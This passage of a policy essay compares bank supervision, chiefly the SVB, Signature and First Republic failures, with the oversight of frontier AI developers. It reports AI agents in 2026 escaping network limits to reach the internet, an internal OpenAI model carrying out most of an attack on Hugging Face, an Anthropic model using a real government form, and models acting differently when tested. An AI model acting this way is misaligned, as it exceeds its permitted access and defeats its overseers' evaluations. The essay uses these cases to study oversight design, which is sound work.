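| **AI Security Institute (UK)** | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
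| **California's Office of Emergency Services** | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | No right in SB 53 | No right in SB 53 |
| **New York's new office** | Will receive similar reports from January 2027 and can write rules requiring more | No right in the RAISE Act | No right in the RAISE Act |

California's attorney general can use a lawsuit to obtain evidence that the Office of Emergency Services can't demand. The case filed against OpenAI in November 2026 may eventually produce internal messages and sworn testimony about the attack on Hugging Face. But a lawsuit usually begins after the damage is done, and the company's lawyers can contest requests for evidence.

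### What testing a model can and cannot show

Testing gives officials evidence that doesn't come from the developer. If a company reports that its safeguards stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon, officials can try to get around those safeguards, and if they succeed, they know the report was wrong. They can also test whether a model finds flaws in real software, and compare models from different companies on the same tasks.

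Officials learn much less when testers fail to get a model to do a task than when they succeed. The model may be unable to do it, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, a problem bank examiners don't face when they review loan files. Officials also need to confirm that the company releases the same model, with the same safeguards, that they tested.

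Pre-release testing would have missed most of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026. An internal-only model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so no release would have triggered a test. A test might have shown that the model was good at hacking, but OpenAI already knew that and was trying to measure how good it was. To find the lapses that let the attack happen, an official would have had to read the logs, ask which evaluations the monitors covered, and talk to the teams that had seen warning signs.

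Testing would probably have missed Anthropic's visa applications too. The model went looking for the real government form when its practice copy didn't work properly, so officials testing it with a working copy would have had little chance of seeing that behavior.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. These incidents support that view, at least for inspection, because many of the failures were in how the company ran its evaluations, and officials can examine that only by looking at the company itself.

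### Why there is nothing to recalculate

Even with full access, an official overseeing AI developers couldn't do a calculation like the one that lowered the imaginary bank's capital ratio from 9% to 7.1%. That calculation works because the examiner and the bank already agree on what capital is, how to count a bad loan and how much capital is enough. They argue about the loans, and once that is settled, a formula determines the legal consequence.

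Suppose a developer tells officials that its model scored 40% on a test of laboratory skills, below the 60% at which the company would add safeguards. Officials could rerun the test and get 45%, but they would still be using the company's test and threshold. If they thought the test was too easy or the threshold too high, they would have no accepted formula for calculating how much more dangerous the model was, and the company could reasonably reply that the officials' view was just another opinion.

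The company also decides which dangers to measure, so officials can depend on its framing even when every number it gives them is correct. For example, a summary that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks thoroughly might omit that agents keep finding ways onto the internet during training, and an official who relied on it might never think to ask about that.

A capital ratio can also mislead, but it gives an examiner a starting point and sets a level at which the bank has to act. Officials overseeing AI could get part of this benefit by setting some definitions themselves. They could require every developer to report how many of its internal runs the monitors covered, or how often an agent got past a network restriction. Officials could check those figures against the logs and compare companies, although the figures wouldn't measure how safe a model is.

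Most of an AI supervisor's work would still concern how a company manages risk, which the Federal Reserve has recently told its examiners to spend less time on. In a memo described by Fortune (2025), it asked them to concentrate on material financial risks and not to become distracted by "processes, procedures, and documentation". That may be sensible at a bank, where an examiner who ignores a badly written policy can still inspect the loans and the capital. But even in banking, weak management and poor internal controls often appear before financial trouble does, according to *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of slides from a Columbia University conference. The slides therefore treat control problems as early warnings, and such problems may be the only warnings available at an AI developer.

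### Putting supervisors inside AI companies

Wills proposes to give officials overseeing AI the kind of access that bank examiners have. Legislators would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports on the developer's tests and safety measures. They could then ask for more information about anything that worried them, sit in on internal meetings and interview employees at any level.

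At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. This approach would let them learn as they went and demand more if the danger proved real. They could also see what developers were doing with unreleased models, which is where OpenAI's problems arose.

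One drawback is that a company might not know what it had to do to stay out of trouble, since so much would depend on an official's judgement. The research on bank examiners gives some support to this objection, because different examiners can give the same bank different ratings. Wills also accepts that officials might use their powers too eagerly and hold back useful products. A written list of reasons for delaying a release and a quick way to appeal would reduce these problems but not remove them.

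In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Michael Bennett builds on Wills's proposal and calls for *dedicated continuous supervision*. Officials would receive information throughout the year instead of at fixed intervals, and particular officials would stay with one company long enough to understand it. Bennett thinks they could be stationed at the company, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors are at power plants, but wouldn't have to be. They could do much of the work remotely and visit when they needed to study a model closely.

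Officials would see the same evidence as the company's safety staff, including logs, models' written reasoning and versions of models without the usual safeguards. Training methods could mostly stay private, because they are the commercial secrets developers care about most and officials would seldom need them. Officials would still see the records that mattered in the OpenAI case.

Continuous access would suit AI better than an annual visit because AI development moves fast. The break-in at Hugging Face came less than two months after OpenAI's first warning, so an examiner who visited once a year could easily have missed both. Someone who spoke to the company's teams every week might have heard about the warning in time to ask what OpenAI was doing about it, but might also have missed its significance, as OpenAI's own staff did.

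### Capture, pay and staffing

Officials who spend years with one company may begin to see things its way. Economists call this *capture*, a term for any tendency of regulators to serve the firms they regulate at the public's expense. An official may go easy on a company because it might later offer a job, or because it is harder to be tough on people one likes and admires. Confidentiality makes capture harder to detect, because outsiders can't see what the official let pass.

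Bennett borrows several remedies from Wills. Agencies can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job in the industry, and do more of the supervision away from the company's offices. They can also ask another organisation to review the supervisors' work.

Two of these remedies can leave officials knowing less. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that examiners based near a bank seem to learn more about it, so keeping officials at a distance may protect their independence but give them less information. Rotation also loses some of the knowledge that a dedicated team is meant to build. But the measured effect of distance was small, and a well-informed official is not much use if captured. Rotation every few years therefore seems reasonable, especially if the whole team doesn't leave at once.

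*Horizontal examinations*, in which one team studies the same issue at several companies, avoid much of this trade-off. They would suit AI well. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that agents had got into other companies' systems. Officials who examined both could have compared their logs and monitoring, then asked whether other developers had checked for similar intrusions. *Supervision Matters* says such examinations find outliers early, but notes that American bank supervisors are moving towards fewer or narrower ones to save effort.

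AI supervision would need relatively few inspectors. The United States has more than 7,000 bank examiners, as Beyhaghi and colleagues note, but it also has thousands of banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier, so teams of that size would require at most 120 people in total. A government could easily afford to pay that many people fairly high salaries.

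Finding 120 people who understand frontier AI and will accept a government salary is harder. Wills suggests that governments can attract some of them by offering a chance to serve the public and make important decisions. That could work for an office with the power to delay a release, but it is less persuasive for a job reading quarterly summaries at an agency that can't request the evidence behind them. Giving officials more authority might therefore help with recruitment as well as inspection.

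Keeping experienced staff is also difficult, even at long-established agencies. A shortage of examiners hampered the FDIC's supervision of Signature Bank before the bank failed in 2023. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that its supervision and regulation division would shrink by about 30% by the end of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) quoted a memo that put the new total at roughly 350, down from an authorised headcount of nearly 500. Banking Dive reported that Bowman hoped most of the reduction would come from retirements, ordinary departures and voluntary buyouts.

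The cut applies to a division of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, so it is smaller than it sounds. The 12 regional Reserve Banks employ the examiners who visit banks, and a letter from the Senate Banking Committee asked for their staff numbers separately. But the Washington division oversees the examiners' work, and its director and two deputies had left earlier in the year. Former regulators said in Central Banking's *Bowman’s Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* that the losses could make supervision less effective. Bowman wanted fewer layers of management and less duplication of other agencies' examinations. The reorganisation has since reached the regions, with the Federal Reserve announcing in October 2026 that it would divide supervision into five regions, each with one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*).

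It is too early to know whether these cuts will make banks riskier. But the Federal Reserve funds itself and charges large banks for their supervision, so Congress did not force the cuts by withholding money. The fees New York will charge AI developers should give its new office a steadier income, but they won't stop a future superintendent from cutting its staff.

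## What supervisors did with their knowledge in three bank failures

The examiners responsible for Silicon Valley Bank had the access that AI officials lack. They began more than 40 examinations and reviews between January 2018 and March 2023 and kept to the required schedule. The bank still failed on 10 March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw most of their deposits in two days.

Signature Bank failed within days of Silicon Valley Bank, and First Republic more than a month later. All three had been among the 30 largest banks in the United States. Tarullo counts six official reports on the failures, two for each bank. The Federal Reserve also released many of its letters to Silicon Valley Bank, which would normally have stayed secret. The FDIC, which supervised the other two banks, did not do the same, so readers can follow the supervision in the original documents only for Silicon Valley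 Bank.

*Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest account of what the bank's supervisors knew and when.

### How safe bonds became dangerous

Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology start-ups and the investors who funded them. When money poured into start-ups in 2020 and 2021, much of it ended up in the bank. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021.

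Federal insurance covers deposits of up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, and these customers kept far more than that. At the end of 2022, 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry.

The bank put much of the money into long-term government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. These almost never default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. An owner who waits ten years gets the full $100 back, but one who needs the money sooner has to sell at a loss.

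Accounting rules let a bank ignore unrealised losses on bonds that it intends to keep until they mature. By the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had an unrealised loss of $15.2 billion on such bonds, against total capital of $15.5 billion. Its official capital ratios were still well above the minimum. Tarullo cites an estimate by the economist Andrew Metrick that valuing the bank's securities at market prices would have turned its capital into a shortfall of $3 billion.

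Higher interest rates also help a bank, because it can usually keep paying depositors less than the market rate. But that benefit lasts only as long as the depositors stay, so the bank's survival depended on them not all leaving at once.

### 2018 to 2021: good ratings and growing doubts

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's banking regulator supervised the bank together. They didn't change its CAMELS ratings, which run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), until seven months before it failed.

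| Date of report | Overall | Management | Liquidity | Sensitivity to market risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| April 2020 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| May 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| August 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Examiners noticed the problem with the deposits early. Their March 2019 report said that most of the bank's funding came from venture capital and private equity firms, which moved large sums at irregular times, and that managers had not formally addressed the risk. The examiners sent the bank a supervisory finding about this, but they also gave it the best possible rating for liquidity because it had plenty of money at the time. The inspector general thinks they should have lowered the rating. The bank advertised who its customers were, but outsiders could not easily learn that examiners thought its managers were unprepared for large withdrawals.

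The examiners had little time to look further. The Federal Reserve used a statistical model, developed for much smaller banks, to calculate how many hours to recommend for each examination topic. The recommended total for Silicon Valley Bank in 2019 was 4,870 hours, including 3,920 on loans and 50 on liquidity. Examiners spent 7,919 hours there that year, but only 6,872 in 2020, when the bank was growing much faster. One Reserve Bank employee called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff". When the pandemic began, officials classed the bank as low risk because its customers weren't hotels or restaurants, and they cancelled five planned examinations.

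In February 2021, examiners sent the bank three urgent findings about its technology and told its managers that they were pursuing an enforcement action. They considered lowering the management rating to 3 and requiring a *memorandum of understanding*, an informal agreement to correct the problems, but then learned that lawyers in Washington would have to review the agreement because of the bank's size. After talking to the California regulator, officials dropped both ideas and decided to monitor the bank's progress instead, so the bank's managers saw supervisors threaten an enforcement action and not carry it out. It is unclear how much the extra legal review influenced the decision.

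By June 2021 the bank's assets had averaged more than $100 billion over four quarters, so stricter rules began to apply and a different team of examiners took over. The San Francisco office had asked for 12 more people in March, and Washington approved six for that year and six for the next. The team wasn't complete until August 2022, 14 months after it took over. In that time the bank's assets grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion.

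Officials had expected the handover, because the bank first passed $100 billion in December 2020. But they didn't want to seem to be imposing the stricter rules early, and one described a constant "tug of war" with the industry. If an AI office took 14 months to build a team for a fast-growing developer, the company could replace its models several times in the meantime.

In a review that began in August 2021, the new examiners quickly found fundamental weaknesses in the bank's liquidity stress tests and its plans for raising money in an emergency. They proposed a lower liquidity rating and discussed lowering the management rating too. But officials in San Francisco and Washington postponed the ratings by six months because they wanted more evidence before contradicting the ones their colleagues had given the bank only four months earlier. The bank did not receive its new ratings until August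 2022.

This was probably the supervisors' best chance to save the bank. At the end of 2021 its unrealised losses were only about $1.6 billion, so it could have sold many of its bonds, or protected itself against higher interest rates, at a bearable cost. Supervisors couldn't have known how quickly rates would rise. But they knew the bank was badly prepared for an emergency, while the public knew only that it was reporting record earnings.

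### 2022 and 2023: the warnings

The Federal Reserve's main interest rate rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. The bank's managers expected rates to fall and removed the hedges that protected it from further increases. Tarullo reports that when the bank's models gave unwelcome results for liquidity and interest-rate risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its behaviour. In July it fell short of a liquidity requirement based on its internal stress test. Managers apparently persuaded supervisors that the shortfall was "operational" and not real, and supervisors took no action.

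By then, a different part of the Federal Reserve had identified the main danger. In June 2022 its surveillance staff in Washington reported that the bank's parent company had some of the highest unrealised losses of any institution. They warned that such companies might have to sell bonds at a large loss if depositors left. They also put the parent company on a watch list of companies whose ratings were likely to fall.

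The San Francisco examiners didn't change their plans. When they finally lowered the bank's overall rating to 3 in August, they wrote that its balance sheet reduced some of the risk from its rapid growth, because 64% of its assets were in cash and bonds, mostly government-backed ones. They were reassured that the bonds wouldn't default and paid too little attention to how much value the bonds had already lost.

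The examiners told the bank in August that they planned a memorandum of understanding. In September the Federal Reserve declared that the bank and its parent company were not well managed and restricted the parent from buying certain kinds of financial business. The memorandum still hadn't been issued when the bank failed six months later.

In November, examiners told the bank that its interest-rate models were unreliable. They decided to lower its market-risk rating to 3, but planned to tell the bank only when they issued all its ratings early in 2023. They scheduled a full review of interest-rate risk for May 2023 because they had given priority to problems with governance and internal audit.

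Investors were also worried by this time. The parent company's shares had fallen almost 30% after an earnings announcement in October. Investors could see from its accounts that its bonds had lost value, but they could not see that examiners distrusted its models or had lowered its rating.

In February 2023, staff used the bank as an example in a presentation to the Federal Reserve's governors about rising interest rates. They reported that the bank's unrealised losses had reached 110% of its capital by the third quarter of 2022. This information reached the governors only a few weeks before the bank failed.

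On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion of new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion for 10 March, the day California's regulator closed the bank. The FDIC later estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank still had an overall rating of 3, which by definition means failure is unlikely, and a liquidity rating of 2, which means satisfactory. It also had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The findings the inspector general describes covered liquidity planning, technology, suppliers, the board, risk management and internal audit, but did not cover interest-rate models until November 2022. Supervisors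 had therefore written to the bank about many problems without making clear which one could cause it to fail.

### Signature and First Republic

Like Silicon Valley Bank, Signature had grown quickly, relied on large uninsured deposits, and served many customers from a single industry, in its case cryptocurrency. But in its account of the failure, the FDIC puts more weight on its own staffing. As Tarullo summarises it, the agency had trouble filling the team assigned to Signature, and the examiners it had lacked the skills and experience for a bank changing so fast. The FDIC may have had too few qualified people at Signature to produce warnings on time, whereas the examiners in San Francisco received warnings and didn't act on them.

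First Republic's failure is harder to blame on supervisors. Its uninsured deposits and interest-rate risk were above the industry average but well below those of the other two banks. Its large depositors withdrew their money after seeing what had happened elsewhere. Tarullo thinks there is a good case that First Republic would have survived if the other two had.

The official reports still criticise the FDIC for acting slowly on the problems it found at First Republic. Its examiners seem to have underestimated how serious those problems could become in a panic. The run would have been difficult to foresee because it began with the failure of banks in a different position, one of which another agency supervised. An official who watches a single AI developer could similarly overlook a weakness that becomes dangerous only after an accident at a competitor.

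All this evidence comes from banks that failed, and Tarullo warns that reasonable decisions can look foolish once everyone knows the outcome. The reports also contain little about supervisors' discussions, so outsiders often can't tell whether an examiner raised the right concern and a superior overruled it.

### Weaker rules and a weaker culture

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review on 28 April 2023, seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review and blamed first the bank's directors and managers, then supervisors who didn't appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and didn't do enough to get the problems they found fixed.

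Barr also blamed changes in policy. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced stricter standards, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed its own rules for all but the biggest banks. According to KQED, the review found that these changes and a shift towards less assertive supervision had allowed the bank's problems to fester.

The claim about culture is difficult to test. The blog bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calls the review's conclusions about culture the most interesting and also "the most nebulous". One official in Washington gave the claim some support, telling the inspector general that the Federal Reserve took the 2018 law as a message to reduce the burden of supervision. But the law firm Davis Polk points out that the inspector general was more critical of supervisory staff than Barr was. The inspector general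 blamed the rule changes only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and did not blame a change of culture under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles.

The timing supports the inspector general on this point. The bank came under the stricter regime in June 2021, and its supervisors then spent over three times as many hours on it as they had in 2019, yet some of the most damaging delays happened after that.

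Stricter rules could still have helped, because they wouldn't have depended on anyone's judgement. Tarullo cites a 2025 article by Greg Feldberg, Carey Mott and Jill Cetina, *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors*, as part of a continuing debate about whether the capital and liquidity rules were too weak. If Silicon Valley Bank had had to subtract its bond losses from its capital, its capital ratio would have fallen visibly during 2022, and examiners would have had a number to act on. The banking agencies proposed changing this rule in 2023 and again in March 2026, but the second proposal was much friendlier to banks overall.

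Barr's review concluded, more cautiously, that tougher requirements might not have prevented SVB's failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

### Too much attention to process?

Banks and their trade associations often complain that examiners care more about committees and documents than about whether a bank is sound. The inspector general found good evidence for this at Silicon Valley Bank. The examiners who took over in 2021 focused on risk management and didn't look closely enough at the bank's deteriorating finances. An official in Washington said the examiners were highlighting management deficiencies while more serious problems emerged.

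But the examiners who supervised the bank before 2021 made nearly the opposite mistake. They knew that its risk management was weak but kept giving it good ratings because its financial results were good. If they had taken the management problems more seriously, the bank might have fixed them before interest rates rose. Some complaints about process were also about money. For example, examiners who criticise a bank's interest-rate model are criticising the tool its managers are supposed to use to estimate how much they could lose.

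The Federal Reserve has since changed its rating system for large bank holding companies. Tarullo explains that a company with satisfactory capital and liquidity can now count as well managed even if examiners rate its governance and controls as deficient. In August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had acceptable ratings for capital and liquidity but a deficient one for governance. The new system might therefore have removed one of the Federal Reserve's two grounds for declaring the parent not well managed. The other ground, the bank's own CAMELS ratings, would have remained.

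### What supervisors gain and lose by speaking up

Tarullo doubts that any of these explanations is enough, because similar failures happened under leaders from both parties and in earlier crises. After many American mortgage lenders collapsed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the economist Edward Kane argued that supervisors had practised *forbearance*, which means delaying or softening action against a firm they know to be in trouble. Closing a lender would make its supervisor look incompetent, so supervisors preferred to keep it open until they had moved to another job, and the delay made the eventual losses larger.

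Tarullo finds this less convincing when a bank isn't obviously close to failure, and Silicon Valley Bank wasn't in 2021. Tarullo also gives little weight to the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Banks have good reason to prefer rigorous people, and one study of examiners' careers suggests that banks hire examiners mainly for their expertise.

Tarullo's own explanation is that examiners tend to avoid raising concerns that their superiors at the agency might reject. An examiner usually needs approval from above to take formal action. If superiors refuse, the examiner loses standing with colleagues and, worse, with the bank, whose managers may start ignoring someone they know has no backing. The decision to drop the enforcement action in February 2021 fits this account, because it probably taught both the examiners and the bank how hard it was to get one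 approved.

Leaders who want strict supervision can weaken it without meaning to. They can't watch every examiner, so they draw up a list of priorities. Examiners who work carefully through the list are safe from criticism, even if the bank later fails because of something that wasn't on it. An examiner who spends that time on an unusual danger takes a personal risk. The longer the list, the less time examiners have to look for unexpected dangers, which are what supervision is supposed to find.

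Tarullo has asked many examiners over the years whether they fear the inspector general's report that follows a costly bank failure. They generally reply that any particular bank is unlikely to fail, while ignoring their superiors' priorities hurts their careers immediately.

Examiners also face pressure mostly to be lenient. A bank that thinks its examiner is too strict can appeal to the examiner's superiors or to a friendly member of Congress, but nobody appeals when an examiner is too lenient. Officials who oversee AI developers may feel this pressure more strongly, since a handful of large developers can easily get a meeting with a governor or the White House.

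Some of these problems can be fixed. After the banks failed, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested that the Federal Reserve set out a clearer process for escalating examiners' concerns. The process could name the officials who must decide and give them a deadline. Tarullo expects only a modest improvement, but a written record would at least have shown who abandoned the enforcement action in 2021 and why. A new AI office could adopt such a process before it receives its first report.

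Tarullo has more hope for artificial intelligence. He proposes that agencies could give a model all their confidential information about banks and have it look for anomalies, and supervisors would then have to investigate each warning and report what they did. The requirement to investigate and report seems more important than the model. Federal Reserve staff in Washington had already identified Silicon Valley Bank as a danger in June 2022, with much simpler tools, but nobody made the examiners in San Francisco respond.

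### A fourth review

Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's old job, was never satisfied with the earlier reports. In October 2023 she said that the Federal Reserve's internal reviews had "not reached entirely consistent conclusions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). In 2026 the Federal Reserve hired a consulting firm, Starling, to review the failures again. Its web page about the project, *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, describes the original review as rushed and limited in scope.

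The first results came in September 2026. *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026), a news report, quotes Bowman's conclusion that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse, which is consistent with what the inspector general reported three years earlier. Campbell (2026) notes in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary report mainly assesses the three previous government reviews.

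There are also doubts about the project's independence. In a June letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) describes Starling as deeply connected to Quarles, who designed the 2019 rule changes, and points out that Bowman voted for them. Barr's review had a similar weakness, since the Federal Reserve was explaining its own mistakes and Barr blamed policies he opposed. When most of the evidence is confidential, the people who choose the reviewer have much influence over which explanation the public hears.

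### Would publicity have saved the bank?

Publishing the bank's ratings would have done more harm than good for most of this period. Until August 2022, depositors would have read that the bank was sound and its liquidity excellent. Tarullo similarly argues that proposals to release more supervisory information can't help when supervisors themselves have missed the problem.

Much of the most important information was public. Bank analysts knew about the losses on the bonds, and Bowman has said signs of trouble in 2022 were visible in regularly published regulatory reports, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Orders Review of 2023 SVB Collapse*. Large depositors had the most to lose, but they did almost nothing until the bank announced it needed capital. Tarullo draws on the economist Gary Gorton to explain why. People treat a bank deposit as money and don't normally investigate whether it is safe.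 When something makes them doubt it, they have no time to investigate, so they withdraw their money before everyone else does.

If supervisors had announced the downgrade in August 2022, they might therefore have started the run seven months early. The bank's losses exceeded its capital by the end of that September, so it would probably still have failed. An announcement in November 2021 about its weak emergency planning would have been more useful. The bank could still have sold bonds then without ruinous losses, and pressure from shareholders might have persuaded its managers to do so. The announcement might also have frightened depositors, but a bank with small losses has a better chance of surviving a run.

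Secrecy probably did more damage by protecting the supervisors from questions. Nobody outside knew that they had threatened an enforcement action and dropped it, or postponed a downgrade because it would contradict their colleagues. A legislator who knew that the Federal Reserve was taking 11 months to issue a rating could have asked why, even without knowing which bank it was for. Tarullo fears that supervisors would communicate more informally if their findings became public, but they would still find it hard to leave dates out of their files.

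An AI developer faces no equivalent of a bank run. If California had announced in June 2026 that OpenAI had not resolved a problem with agents reaching the internet, someone might have asked why the tests were still running.

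## Whether private pressure works, and what powers stand behind it

The three failures of 2023 are a poor sample for judging bank supervision, because inspectors general don't write reports about banks that examiners rescued. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) avoids this problem by using confidential records of American commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. The records cover more than 200,000 examinations and about 10,000 banks, of which roughly 550 failed.

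### Most failures didn't surprise the examiners

In their last year, 70% of failed banks had a CAMELS rating of 5, the worst possible, and another 17% had a 4. Only 7% had a 1 or a 2. Among all banks, 4s and 5s made up only 3% of ratings. Silicon Valley Bank, which had a 2 until seven months before it failed, was a rare exception.

Correia and colleagues also tested how well the ratings would work as a warning system. A system that caught about 75% of the banks that failed within a year would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the others. Catching close to 90% would mean wrongly flagging about 5%. If 20 of 5,000 banks were going to fail within a year, the first system would catch 15 of them and wrongly flag up to 50 healthy banks, while the second would catch about 18 and wrongly flag about 250. Agencies with thousands of examiners could investigate either list.

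These figures somewhat overstate how well examiners predict failure, because supervisors both rate a bank and help decide when to close it. Of the 557 commercial banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 failed on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers for closing banks. A rating of 5 is therefore partly a forecast and partly a sign of what officials already plan to do.

The warnings also come late. In the five years before failure, about half of the failing banks' ratings were 1 or 2. Further ahead of a failure, simple figures from banks' public accounts predicted it better than the secret ratings did.

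About 30% of banks with a rating of 5 failed within the next three years. Some of the others may have survived because supervisors made them raise capital or take less risk, but some would have recovered anyway or found a buyer. We can't tell from the ratings how many belong in each group.

### What a stricter examiner changes

Examiners spend the most time on the weakest banks, so comparing strictly supervised banks with others would be misleading. Correia and colleagues instead relied on the chance timing of examinations. Many smaller banks with state charters alternate between examinations led by a federal agency and by their state, and earlier research had found that federal examiners gave the same bank worse ratings than state examiners did. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some of these banks happened to be due for a federal examination and others for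 a state one.

Banks that had a federal examiner early in the crisis also got more attention for years afterwards, because overstretched agencies concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled. The table gives the estimated effects among about 3,600 banks, mostly from mid-2008 to the end of 2013.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of stricter supervision, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
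| Chance of a rating of 3 or worse | 21% | +9.5 |
| Provisions for bad loans, as a share of loans | 0.9% | +0.2 |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 18% | +5.7 |
| Total dividends, as a share of pre-crisis assets | 11% | −1.4 |
| Chance of failing | 3.4% | +3.2 |
| Cost to the FDIC when a bank failed, as a share of its assets | 22% | −9 |
| Growth in lending | 14% | −5.8 |

Stricter supervision made banks much more likely to fail. Correia and colleagues attribute this to banks that the crisis had already made insolvent. Strict examiners forced these banks to admit their losses and closed them, while lenient examiners let similar banks carry on. An insolvent bank with insured deposits has good reason to gamble, because its owners keep the winnings and the FDIC covers most of the losses. The effect on failures was about twice as large at banks in areas where house prices had fallen most,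 which fits this explanation.

Among the banks that failed, those with stricter supervision closed about 14 months sooner. This estimate and the one for the FDIC's costs are less certain than the rest because they rely on only 116 failures. The slower growth in lending hurt borrowers during a recession, although some of the loans that weren't made would have gone to companies that could never repay them. By the end of 2018 the difference in lending had disappeared. Correia and colleagues say they can't tell whether supervision as a whole was too strict or too lenient.

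Much of the effect came through the banks' accounts. After an examination, 30% of banks in their last year before failure lowered a figure they had already reported for capital or another part of their equity, and hardly any raised one. Over the five years before failure, the typical failing bank's equity fell by about 9% of its assets, and nearly half of that fall appeared only when the bank revised its reports. In a later version of the paper, Correia and colleagues' central argument is that officials close banks on the basis of hard numbers that supervision helps to produce.

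The reports that banks had to correct are public, so private examinations often made public documents more accurate. The study therefore can't show what secret pressure achieves alone. It measures the effect of a strict examiner who can also require corrections to the public record and issue public orders.

Woods compared a supervisor to a doctor, but Correia and colleagues prefer the comparison to a restaurant inspector, who can't rescue a failing restaurant but can warn customers and close the kitchen. That comparison is slightly awkward for private pressure, because restaurant inspectors post their grades in the window.

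### Pressure that stays secret

*Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management* (Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues, 2017) came closer to measuring secret pressure. It examines informal enforcement actions and rating downgrades using FDIC records from 1996 to 2014.

They assumed that each bank has a target for its capital ratio and moves part of the way towards it every year:

change in capital ratio = *λ* × (target ratio − current ratio)

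Here *λ* is the speed of adjustment. Suppose a bank has a capital ratio of 10% and wants to reduce it to 8%, perhaps by paying larger dividends. If *λ* is 0.5, the ratio will be 9% after a year. If a private warning lowers *λ* to 0.25, the ratio will be 9.5%, so the bank will hold more capital than it wanted to.

Fissel and colleagues found this kind of slowdown before the 2008 crisis among banks that had more capital than their target. Rating downgrades had the clearest effect, and the evidence for informal agreements was weaker. Supervisory pressure had no clear effect on banks that had less capital than their target. It seems to have been better at stopping banks from running down their capital than at getting them to raise more.

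The pattern changed during the crisis, from 2008 to 2010, when banks short of capital moved towards their targets faster if they had poor ratings. The effect was more than three times as large for ratings of 4 and 5 as for a rating of 3. According to the paper's abstract, formal, public orders also slowed the fall in capital during these years, but that claim looks too strong because the results for banks trying to reduce their capital were not statistically significant. It is hard to see any consistent effect after 2010.

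The paper's most useful finding may be that earlier researchers probably credited public orders with some of the effects of private pressure. Most of them studied only public orders because those were the only ones they could see, but supervisors have often tried something private first.

In *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, Gopalan and Granja (2024) used confidential ratings to test whether supervisors noticed the danger from rising interest rates that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank. Before rates rose in 2022, supervisors lowered the market-risk rating of about 6% of the banks they examined, regardless of how exposed the banks were to higher rates. Afterwards they lowered it for 16% of the most exposed fifth of banks and 8% of the least exposed fifth. Supervisors had therefore understood part of the problem at many banks that never made the news.

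But they started only in the second quarter of 2022, after many banks had disclosed large losses on their bonds. They were no more likely to downgrade banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits, although some of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. Until early 2023, around the time Silicon Valley Bank failed, they also paid little attention to losses on bonds that banks said they would hold to maturity.

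Banks responded to the downgrades by holding fewer long-term bonds and more cash. Secret pressure could have caused this, but the most exposed banks might have reduced their risk anyway, and Gopalan and Granja had only a short period to study. They estimate that if supervisors had started downgrading banks two quarters earlier, losses at the end of 2022 would have been lower by $9.44 billion, only about 1% of the core capital of the banks concerned.

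The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute concludes in a summary of the research that supervisors probably save many more banks than fail. The paper itself says only that the downgrades may have prevented some failures. That caution seems right, because a private downgrade that reduces losses by such a small amount would save only a bank that was already close to the line between failure and survival. To get a bigger change, supervisors would have had to demand more than a downgrade did.

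### From a private promise to a closed bank

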